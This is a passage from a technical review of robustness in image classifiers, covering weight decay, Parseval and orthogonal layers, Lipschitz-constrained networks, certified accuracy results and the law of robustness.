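The ordinary networks already had weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout, so the Parseval networks beat a regularised baseline, though not in every case. A version that kept the weight matrices nearly orthogonal but didn't average the residual branches fell to 61.4% on CIFAR-10 at 33 decibels, below the ordinary network. When Cisse and colleagues added adversarial training, the Parseval network scored 39.6% on CIFAR-100 at 33 decibels, compared with 51.8% for the ordinary network.

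These attacks were small as well as simple. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a root mean square of about 0.53, so a perturbation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 33 decibels changes each pixel by about 3/255, or about 1.4/255 if the ratio refers to images with normalised pixel values. The single-step attack also misses many adversarial examples that AutoAttack would find, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower than those reported. The results show that Parseval networks resist one weak attack better, but we can't tell how much of that advantage would remain under a strong attack.

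Liang and Huang left Parseval networks out of their tests because the method may not control the true norm of a convolutional layer. It reshapes the kernel into a matrix, whose norm can be lower than the layer's. But Cisse and colleagues also divide the layer's output by the square root of the number of kernel positions, which makes the reshaped norm a valid upper bound. Liang and Huang therefore excluded a method that does limit the layers' norms, at least if no later batch normalisation restores the scale.

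Cisse and colleagues found that, in a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, weight decay left many singular values of the weight matrices close to zero, especially in the higher layers, while Parseval training kept nearly all of them close to 1. A network whose layers suppress many directions in their input has fewer ways to separate the classes, which could reduce its margins along with its Lipschitz constant.

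Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalised only the largest singular value of each weight matrix. They wanted networks that were less sensitive to perturbations of the test data. Their networks generalised better to new images than those trained with other methods, but generalisation isn't the same as robust accuracy. In Liang and Huang's tests, weight decay of 0.01 improved generalisation but reduced robustness.

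### Weight decay within adversarial training

Weight decay has clearer benefits when combined with adversarial training. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared 21 earlier papers on CIFAR-10. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Researchers had paid little attention to this choice, but when Pang and colleagues used PGD training at ε = 8/255, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Of the three values, 0.0005 worked best, and a wide residual network trained with it had 52.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

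One reason is robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. Pang and colleagues found that networks with less weight decay learned faster but overfitted more. Overfitting can't be the whole reason, because the largest weight decay still gave the most robust network when they lowered the learning rate before overfitting set in.

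More weight decay helps only up to a point. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tested five values with another adversarially trained network:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 82.5% | 48.3% |
| 0.0004 | 85.0% | 49.7% |
| 0.0005 | 85.4% | 54.1% |
| 0.0006 | 84.1% | 52.7% |
| 0.0007 | 83.8% | 49.7% |

*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which too little weight decay allows overfitting and too much gives a network with small weights that fits the training data poorly. The best value also depends on the architecture. Pang and colleagues had to use a weight decay of 0.00005 with several activations other than ReLU, including ELU and tanh, because 0.0005 made those networks much worse.

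An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, makes the stronger claim that weight decay "appears superior to adversarial training", because it remains stable over a wider range of conditions and adversarial training tends to worsen other weaknesses. It also reports that combining the two produced a small network with good robustness to several kinds of attack. The near-zero accuracies at 4/255 and 8/255 suggest that weight decay cannot replace adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but the benefit of combining them agrees with Pang and colleagues' results.

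These experiments do not show that small norms caused the improvement, because they varied the weight decay, which in networks with batch normalisation changes the effective learning rate as well as the norms. The results are still evidence against a general version of Liang and Huang's explanation. Adversarial training searches for networks that are flat near the data, so if weight penalties made such networks harder to find, they should harm adversarial training the most, but a moderate penalty helped.

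### Perceptrons trained with Muon

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited layer norms with the help of Muon, a training algorithm that keeps the spectral norm of each weight update at or below the learning rate η. This turns ordinary weight decay into a strict limit. Decay multiplies a layer's norm w by 1 − λη, and the update can add at most η, so the norm stops growing when

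w = w · (1 − λη) + η

which gives w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no layer's spectral norm can grow beyond 10. Common optimisers such as AdamW don't limit the spectral norm of an update, so with them weight decay gives no such guarantee.

Newhouse and colleagues also developed the "spectral soft cap", an approximate version of singular value clipping that is faster to compute. It applies two polynomials to the weight matrix, x − αx³ and then x + αx³, which together lower large singular values much more than small ones. For a given learning rate, they calculate the smallest α that keeps the norm below the limit.

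Newhouse and colleagues compared two small fully connected networks, each with three weight matrices and about 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained one with Muon and a soft cap of 3, and the other with AdamW and weight decay. The product bound was 15.2 for the Muon network and 7,618.8 for the AdamW network. On 2,000 test images, the Muon network's accuracy fell more slowly as the size of an ℓ2 attack increased.

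The bounds use a norm that divides a vector's length by the square root of its dimension. In the ordinary ℓ2 norm, with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, they are about 0.87 and 435. The first is small enough to be informative, because it means a perturbation of length 0.5 can move the vector of logits by at most 0.43.

This comparison uses one pair of networks trained from a single random seed. The two differ in optimiser and learning rate as well as in how they limit the weights, so the gain in robustness may not come from the cap alone. An accuracy of 45% is far below the 90% or more of Liang and Huang's networks, and a constraint that suits a small perceptron may be too strict for a network that has to fit the data much better.

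Newhouse and colleagues found that a tight limit on layer norms reduced accuracy in transformers that predict the next token of a text. With a limit of 1 on each layer's norm, a transformer with 145 million parameters had a Lipschitz bound of 10 and an accuracy of 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline's accuracy, they had to raise the limit to 16, which raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. Even with this looser limit, the largest activation on a sample of text was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. The experiment measured accuracy and stability in training but did not test robustness to attack.

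### Why the results differ

The results probably differ mainly because the limits were not equally tight. Small norms guarantee stability only if their product is small compared with the margins. The Muon perceptron had three layers and no batch normalisation, so capping each layer's norm at 3 gave a meaningful bound. Liang and Huang's networks were much deeper, and a penalty that reduces a bound from, say, 10¹² to 10⁹ guarantees no more robustness. Whether the penalty helps or harms then depends on its side effects on training.

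The methods also affect the smaller singular values differently. Clipping and the soft cap leave them mostly unchanged, Parseval training raises them towards 1, and weight decay shrinks them. This could explain why clipping improved ResNet's robustness while strong weight decay reduced it, but it doesn't explain why clipping failed with VGG and RegNet.

A mismatch between the norm and the attack could have weakened some of the results. Liang and Huang limited spectral norms by clipping but used ℓ∞ attacks, while the Muon experiment paired spectral norms with ℓ2 attacks, which match. But ℓ∞ norm decay had one of the worst results even though it matches the ℓ∞ attack, so a mismatch can't explain all of the failures.

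The strength of weight decay doesn't explain the contrast with adversarial training either. The shrinkage at each step is the weight decay multiplied by the learning rate. Pang and colleagues' best weight decay, 0.0005, was a twentieth of the 0.01 that did so much harm in Liang and Huang's tests, but their initial learning rate was ten times higher. Their shrinkage was therefore 0.00005, compared with 0.0001 for Liang and Huang at a weight decay of 0.01 and 0.00001 at 0.001. ResNet, SENet and RegNet all lost robust accuracy at both of Liang and Huang's settings, and Pang and colleagues' best setting lies between them. The biggest difference is the training objective. In adversarial training, the loss already favours flatness around the training images, and weight decay helps the network to keep that flatness on new ones, whereas ordinary training produces little flatness to keep.

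## Certified robustness, where a small Lipschitz bound is required

A robust network can have large layer norms, but certifying its robustness from its Lipschitz constant requires a small, proven upper bound L on that constant. The certificate guarantees that no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than margin / (√2 · L) changes the prediction. If the true constant is 10 but the best proven bound is 10,000, the guaranteed radius is a thousand times smaller than the true constant would allow.

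On CIFAR-10, researchers usually report certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A margin of 3 is enough to certify this radius only if the Lipschitz bound is at most 15. The ten-layer MNIST network that Scaman and Virmaux measured had a product bound of 4.5 million, so it would need a margin of about 900,000 to be certified at the same radius. The steepest slope they found in that network was 108.

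Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, therefore treat robustness and certifiability as independent properties. A network may be very hard to fool even if no one can prove it. A linear classifier with small margins is easy to fool, although we can calculate the exact distance from any input to its decision boundary. The researchers add that finding a better bound after training may not help much, because ordinary training does nothing to push the decision boundary away from the data.

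### Certificates that don't need small norms

Interval bounds start from the range of values that an attacker can give each pixel, and from these they calculate a range for every unit, layer by layer. Consider again the pixel threshold that rises from 0 at x = 0.4 to 1 at x = 0.6. One way to write it is

1 − ReLU(1 − 5 · ReLU(x − 0.4))

With an attack radius of 0.3, the ranges are:

| | Black pixel | White pixel |
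|---|---|---|
| x | 0 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 1 |
| ReLU(x − 0.4) | 0 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 1 − 5 · ReLU(x − 0.4) | 1 | −2 to −0.5 |
| Output | 0 | 1 |

The interval bounds prove that the attacker can't change the output at all. The global Lipschitz constant of 5 proves only that the output moves by at most 1.5, which is more than the difference between black and white. If we replace the 5 with 1,000, the interval bounds are still exact, but the Lipschitz bound is 200 times worse.

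Interval bounds can be loose too. The same threshold written as 5 · ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5 · ReLU(x − 0.6) gives a range of −0.5 to 2.5 for the white pixel, because the calculation ignores that the two units rise and fall together. A layer multiplies the width of the widest range by at most its ℓ∞ norm, and ReLU never widens a range, so interval bounds are never worse than the bound from the product of the ℓ∞ norms. They are much better when ReLU cuts ranges off at zero.

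Randomised smoothing doesn't use the weights at all. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1/8 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.16.

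This formula has the same structure as the Lipschitz certificate, with Φ⁻¹(p₁) and Φ⁻¹(p₂) in place of the logits. Each has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ with respect to the input, however steep the original network is. The small constant comes from the noise instead of the weights. But users have to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, note that the estimation usually takes several thousand predictions per input.

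Exact verification doesn't require small norms either. A solver uses the network's weights to check whether any permitted perturbation changes the prediction, but this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Certifying a Lipschitz-constrained network takes one ordinary prediction per image, and the guarantee holds with certainty.

### Orthogonal layers

The product bound is loose partly because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because all their singular values are 1. They preserve every distance, so a stack of them has both a product bound and a true constant of 1. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't preserve every distance, but Luo and colleagues show that if its rows are orthonormal, it preserves distances in some directions, removes the others, and still has a constant of 1.

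Limiting each layer's spectral norm to 1 without making the layers orthogonal would also guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But if most of the singular values were 0.5, ten layers would shrink most differences between images by a factor of about 1,000, and the margins would shrink with them.

A normal training step doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal. Most methods therefore train an unrestricted matrix θ and calculate an orthogonal one from it:

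- **Björck iteration** repeatedly replaces a matrix A with A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)), where I is the identity matrix. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP) uses this method.
- **The matrix exponential** takes exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal. For a 2×2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number a, and the result is a rotation by the angle a.
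- **The Cayley transform** takes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with A = θ − θᵀ. In the 2×2 case this is a rotation by 2 · arctan(a), which can approach 180° but never reach it.

Convolutions are harder because the layer's full matrix has to be orthogonal, and that matrix is too large to handle directly. BCOP assembles the kernel from smaller orthogonalised pieces. Other methods use a Fourier transform to split the convolution into small matrices and make each one orthogonal. These methods need the transform and its inverse in every layer, for both training and prediction.

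*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids both the conversion from θ and the convolution. It starts with orthogonal matrices and multiplies each one by exp(A) at every training step, where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. This makes exp(A) orthogonal, so the product is also orthogonal and the layer keeps its constant of 1. Because A is small, I + A + ½A² is usually close enough to exp(A). Once per epoch, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

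LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some of the channels by one pixel in each direction and mixing the channels with orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues chose shifts because of a theorem about convolutions within a single channel with circular padding. When the kernel is much smaller than the image, such a convolution preserves all distances only if the kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes the convolution a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

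### Activations that preserve the gradient

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it blocks the gradient at every inactive unit. If half the units in each layer are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly across them all, each layer passes on 1/√2 of the gradient's length, and 20 layers pass on about 0.1%. When every layer's norm is fixed at 1, no layer can scale the gradient back up. ReLU networks with such small norms also can't compute some simple functions, including |x|.

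GroupSort sorts the values within each group, so it passes on the whole gradient in a different order. The usual version, MinMax, uses groups of two. Hu and colleagues show that it does the same as an absolute value between two rotations. For a pair (a, b), the larger value is

½(a + b) + ½|a − b|

and the smaller one has a minus sign in the middle. So we can rotate the pair by 45° to get its sum and difference, up to a factor of √2, take the absolute value of the difference, and rotate back. An absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and rotations preserve length, so nothing shrinks the gradient. LipNeXt simply takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels and leaves the rotations to its orthogonal matrices.

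Batch normalisation and ordinary attention layers need replacing too, because both can exceed the Lipschitz limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A constraint that training only encourages

A network that approximately satisfies a Lipschitz limit has no certificate. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) combines a neural network with a classifier that picks the class whose prototype, or typical example, is nearest to the network's output. If the correct prototype is 3 away and the nearest wrong one is 5 away, the output is guaranteed to be able to move by (5 − 3)/2 = 1 before the answer changes. If the network has a local Lipschitz constant of L, the input can therefore move by at least 1/L.

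To keep L small, training added random noise to each image and penalised the network whenever its output moved more than 0.032 times as far as the input. After training, the output exceeded this limit for 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. On average, it moved 0.028 times as far as the input on MNIST and 0.081 times on CIFAR-10.

Even these averages are much lower than the constants that matter for attacks, because random noise rarely points in the direction that the network stretches most. The CIFAR-10 network maps 3,072 inputs to 64 outputs. If it is roughly linear over the distances sampled, it stretches random noise on average by at most √(64/3,072), or about 14%, of its spectral norm. An average stretch of 0.081 then implies a local Lipschitz constant of at least 0.56, over 17 times the target.

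The penalty still improved robustness in some tests. On MNIST, the prototype classifier trained with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, while all the networks trained without it fell to nearly zero. But on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the prototype classifier was 0.194 with or without the penalty. Khan and colleagues describe the robustness as empirical and don't claim a certificate.

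### How the loss trades accuracy for margin

A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not help if the margins are close to zero. To certify a prediction at a radius of 36/255, a network with L = 1 needs a margin of 0.2. If the other nine logits are equal, softmax at this margin gives the correct class a probability of only 12%, so the ordinary cross-entropy loss is only slightly lower than for a uniform guess.

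The usual remedy, applied only during training, subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's logit and divides all the logits by a temperature before computing the cross-entropy. With the offset, a margin of ξ counts as a tie in the loss, so training keeps enlarging margins that are already positive. The network can't have large margins everywhere because its score can only change slowly between classes. A large offset therefore widens the margins on some images but causes the network to misclassify some difficult ones.

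An experiment by Prach and Lampert shows how much the choice of loss matters. They designed a single architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and trained it with different losses. One loss gave 93.2% clean accuracy, about as good as an ordinary convolutional network, and another gave 61.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

Chiron and colleagues varied L instead, which is equivalent to varying the temperature. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5:

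| Training | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| LiST, ξ = 0 | 86.6% | 34.5% | 43.3% |
| LiST, ξ = 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% |
| PGD training, no limit on L | 87.0% | none | 61.9% |
| Ordinary training, no limit on L | 93.0% | none | 0.3% |

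Raising L from 1 to 4 improved all three accuracies, because the tighter limit had prevented the network from fitting the data. Beyond 4, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy collapsed. At L = 128, a certificate needs a margin of about 26, and increasing margins to that size barely reduces the loss. Yet this network classified a third of the images correctly under AutoAttack, at a radius over three times the certified one. AutoAttack suggests that most of the network's robustness is real, but the bound of 128 is too large to prove it.

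LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) chooses the Lipschitz limit L automatically. After each epoch, it finds the temperature T that best matches the network's confidence to its accuracy on held-out images, then divides L by T. T is above 1 when the network is overconfident, so L falls, and L rises when the network is underconfident. Once L settles, LiST fixes it and adds the held-out images to the training set. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 whether it started at 0.01 or at 10, with a spread of less than 3%.

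The network this procedure finds is well calibrated but not the most robust. Its certified accuracy was 34.5% without an offset, compared with 62.1% for L = 4, and adding an offset of 3 raised the procedure's accuracy to 63.1%. The 34.5% is uncertain because another experiment in the same paper gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting, and this difference is much larger than the reported variation between runs.

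### The best certified accuracies

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the highest certified accuracies to date for Lipschitz-constrained networks on nearly every measure they used. Their best results, all for ℓ2 perturbations, were:

| Dataset | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
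| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A diffusion model produced the generated images, which were added to the ordinary training set. The two ImageNet rows are separate networks with 2 billion parameters each, trained for different radii. The previous best certified accuracy among Lipschitz-constrained networks at radius 1 was 14.2%.

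These radii are small. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.65 on the scale from 0 to 255, less than the smallest possible change in an 8-bit image, which is 1. A perturbation of the same length could instead change a single value by 36.

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate under attack than Lipschitz-constrained ones, though the published figures rarely use the same radius. In the comparison by Chiron and colleagues, a PGD-trained network kept 61.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, against 53.0% for their best constrained network, and the PGD network was a baseline rather than a record. For ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% under AutoAttack in 2024. That figure is not proven, whereas the 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is, and the two sets of perturbations differ so much that comparing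 the figures doesn't show which kind of network is more robust.

### Too little data

Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit their training data very robustly, which suggests that the limit itself does not cause the gap between clean and certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained one on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs with a large offset and without data augmentation. It reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set, even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. Its certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius.

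More data narrowed this gap. When Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with total computation fixed, each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 points. Extra computation alone helped much less. Hu and colleagues similarly raised the certified accuracy of one LipNeXt network from 73.2% to 79.2% by adding generated images to the training data. Without those images, making the network larger eventually improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy.

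Prach and Lampert use a theoretical example to show why robust classification can need so much more data. Suppose an image consists of many large features, each equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature and always be right. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier must predict the label from the large ones. If the label is an arbitrary function of them, the classifier can only memorise the combinations in its training set. Prach and Lampert choose enough features for the training set to cover at most 1 in 64 combinations. The classifier has to guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

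CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. An ordinary network trained only on the components after the first 512, which contain about 2% of the variation, reached about 85% accuracy. One trained only on the first 16, which contain 72% of the variation, reached 43%. When both sets were used together, an ordinary network reached 86%, but a constrained network reached only 35% robust accuracy. Ordinary networks evidently get much of their accuracy from components that vary too little for a robust network to use.

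### Was the test of BCOP fair?

Liang and Huang use BCOP as evidence against regularising norms. They attacked its published CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The network's robust accuracy was 8.4%, compared with the 59.5% they cite as the state of the art, and its clean accuracy was only 72.2%.

The attack uses ℓ∞ perturbations, but BCOP certifies robustness to ℓ2 perturbations by making each layer orthogonal, which limits the layer's spectral norm to 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which is 12 times the usual certified radius of 36/255 and four times the largest radius in Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. With L = 1, a certificate for perturbations of that length would need a margin of about 2.5, compared with 0.2 at the usual radius. BCOP came with no guarantee of robustness at that distance, while the best ℓ∞ methods trained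 on attacks of this kind.

The 8.4% is even mildly favourable to BCOP. In Liang and Huang's experiments, networks trained with weight decay, norm decay or singular value clipping had almost no accuracy at this radius, although most had over 90% clean accuracy.

The gap is smaller when attack and constraint use the same norm. In Chiron and colleagues' ℓ2 comparison, the best constrained network was 9 points behind PGD training under AutoAttack, rather than 51. So Liang and Huang are right that norm constraints weren't the best way to get high accuracy under attack, but their comparison greatly exaggerates the difference. It also omits the constraint's benefit, a proof of robustness, which none of the adversarially trained networks has.

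Liang and Huang also object that GroupSort and BCOP change the architecture, so any gain in robustness might come from that change and not from the smaller norms. This is a reasonable doubt about accuracy under attack. In Chiron and colleagues' experiment, the networks with L between 1 and 128 share one architecture, and their accuracy under AutoAttack varied from 32.8% to 51.8%, so the limit matters. But even with the loosest limit, L = 128, the network was far more robust than an ordinary ResNet-18, which had 0.3% accuracy. A larger L amounts to a lower temperature, so the layers' relative stretching is controlled just as tightly at L = 128. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of this control from that of the other changes to the architecture. The objection doesn't apply to certified accuracy, because the proof depends only on the bound and the margin.

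### Why ℓ∞ certificates are harder

The obvious way to certify against ℓ∞ attacks is to limit every layer's ℓ∞ norm to 1. With activations that act on one unit at a time, such as ReLU, this makes some easy problems nearly impossible to certify.

Take an all-black image with n pixels and turn one pixel white, then start again with a different pixel, until we have tried all n. For each unit in the network, add up how much its value changes in the n cases:

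1. In the first layer, turning pixel j white changes a unit by the absolute value of its weight for that pixel. These absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the unit's total is at most 1.
2. An activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't increase any of the changes.
3. A unit in the next layer forms a weighted sum of units whose totals are at most 1, and its absolute weights also add up to at most 1. Its own total is therefore at most 1 too.

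The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the output's changes also add up to at most 1, however deep or wide the network is. For at least one pixel, the output must therefore change by 1/n or less.

Now suppose the task is to tell the black image from the images with a single white pixel. The two classes are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, and checking whether the brightest pixel exceeds 0.5 is robust at every radius below 0.5. But if the network's score is negative for the black image and positive for all the others, the black image's score is within 1/n of some other image's score. Because the two scores have opposite signs, one of them is at most 1/(2n) from zero, so the certified radius for that image is at most 1/(2n). With two pixels this is 0.25, half of the possible radius. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it is about 0.0006.

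Larger norms would let the network solve the task with wide margins, but they would also raise the product bound. For the output to change by 1 in all n cases, the product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms must be at least n, even though the function that returns the brightest pixel's value has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The larger bound would therefore cancel the benefit of the wider margins to the certificate.

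Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that all networks of this standard type have these limits, even with only two inputs. Operations that compare several values, such as a maximum, avoid them. GroupSort is one such operation, which is why GroupSort networks with ℓ∞ layer norms of 1 can approximate any function with an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1.

Another design, the ℓ∞-distance network, replaces the weighted sum in each unit with

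‖x − w‖∞ + b

where w is the unit's weight vector and b its bias. This distance never changes faster than x does, so every unit has a Lipschitz constant of 1 whatever its weights are, and there is no norm to limit. A single unit with w = 0 and b = −0.5 solves the white-pixel task with the largest possible margins. Zhang and colleagues' own architecture, SortNet, sorts a unit's inputs by size and then takes a weighted sum, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives a maximum, and spreading it gives something closer to an average. This also makes training easier, because a maximum passes the gradient back to only one of its inputs at a time.

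## What theory says about Lipschitz constants and weight norms of trained networks

Robust classifiers with small Lipschitz constants exist for any separated data, but the existence proofs allow networks of any size and don't show that training will find such a classifier. A network of limited size may need a large Lipschitz constant to fit its data, and gradient descent may converge to a non-robust network even when a robust one exists.

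### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of networks that fit noisy data closely. Suppose a training set has n examples with d input values each, scaled so that a typical input has length 1, and labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once we know the input, so no predictor can have a lower mean squared error on new data. If a network with p parameters has a mean squared error of σ² − τ or less on the training data, then with high probability

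L ≥ (τ/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Here L is the global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a single real-valued output. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The output changes smoothly with the parameters, and no parameter exceeds some polynomial in n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L is almost always close to its average. The chance that it differs from the average by t or more is at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere have this property.
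- The labels are noisy, so σ² is above zero.

Without label noise, a small network may fit the data with a small Lipschitz constant. For example, if the label is always half the first input value, a single weight fits the data perfectly with a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. In Liang and Huang's separated data, the input determines the label, so the noise variance σ² is zero and the law of robustness doesn't apply. Bubeck and Sellke point out that even with noisy labels, the law doesn't apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level.

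### Why a small network has to be steep

The main idea of the proof is easiest to see for an exact fit to random labels of 1 and −1. Take one function f with Lipschitz constant L, and suppose its average output is zero or less. To fit an example labelled 1, the output must exceed the average by at least 1. By isoperimetry, the chance of this is roughly exp(−d/(2cL²)) at most. About n/2 examples have this label, so the chance that f fits them all is at most about

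exp(−nd/(4cL²))

If the average is above zero, the same reasoning applies to the examples labelled −1.

If training can select any of N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times the chance for a single function. Rounding each of the p parameters to a fine grid makes the network family finite, with log N about p, apart from a logarithmic factor. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/(4cL²), or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/(4cp)).

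For the CIFAR-10 training set, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore the constants and logarithms and set τ and σ to 1, the law gives:

| Parameters | Lower bound on L, inputs of length 1 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (one per image) | 55 |
| 11 million (about the size of ResNet-18) | 3.7 |
| 154 million | 1 |

A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a length of about 29, so the bounds in those units are about 29 times smaller. For ResNet-18, the bound becomes 0.13. The network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that Béthune and colleagues trained to memorise random CIFAR-100 labels is therefore not a counterexample. A second reason is that its scores didn't have to reach 1 and −1.

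The table ignores large constant factors. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives explicit constants, though it doesn't try to optimise them. Its version of the law multiplies the square root by 1/512 and divides by the root of a logarithm, which reduces the bound for ResNet-18 from 3.7 to less than 0.01. Two inputs are enough to give a stronger bound. If they have length 1 and are at right angles, they are 1.41 apart, so giving them scores of 1 and −1 requires L to be at least 1.41. The law is therefore more useful for understanding how L changes with n, d and p than for estimating its size in a particular network.

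Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with experiments, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". On MNIST, robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% when adversarially trained networks reached roughly 200,000 parameters, and to 95% at about 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 images, and real digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, nd is between about 1 million and 10 million. The same reasoning suggests a robust ImageNet network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained ones had at most about a billion. It requires several leaps, including treating ordinary test error as label noise and applying an ℓ2 theorem to ℓ∞ attacks.

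### Steep somewhere, but where?

Bubeck and Sellke measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, so a network below their lower limit on size is non-robust by definition. But the Lipschitz constant is the network's steepest slope anywhere. They note that a network can fit the data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small, in which case the network is flat over nearly all of the input space.

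One of their constructions can be adapted to show the difference between local and global Lipschitz constants. If all the training inputs are at least 1 apart, each can have a bump that equals its label within a distance of 0.1, falls linearly to zero at 0.5, and stays zero beyond that. The sum of these bumps fits every label and has a local constant of zero within 0.1 of each training input, but its global constant is 2.5. Specifying the bumps takes about n(d + 1) parameters, close to the number that the law requires for a smooth fit.

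The law requires smaller networks to be steeper, but the steep regions may be too far from the data to help an attacker. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for classifiers that addresses this. It replaces the Lipschitz constant, which depends on how the scores are scaled, with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary.

Their theorem covers a finite family of classifiers, with the logarithm of the family's size in place of p. It assumes isoperimetric inputs, two classes, and p of at least n. Suppose every classifier in the family makes errors on new data at a rate of at least R, and one has a training error clearly below R. Then, with high probability, that classifier's average distance to the boundary is at most of order

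√(p/(nd))

With p = n and d = 3,072, this distance to the boundary is about 0.018 for inputs of length 1, ignoring constants. A small classifier that memorises noise is therefore fragile on typical inputs, whatever the norms of its layers. For the distance to be of order 1, p must be of order nd, as in the original law.

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a 2023 paper by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. These models are not robust by the paper's measure of sensitivity, however many parameters they have.

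### Large weights can permit a smoother fit

The law's assumption about the size of the weights matters for the argument over layer norms. For deep networks whose product bound is at most B, Bubeck and Sellke derive a lower bound on L of order

√(nd/(p · log B))

This bound falls as B rises. Raising the product bound from 10⁶ to 10¹² doubles the logarithm and lowers this bound by a factor of 1.4.

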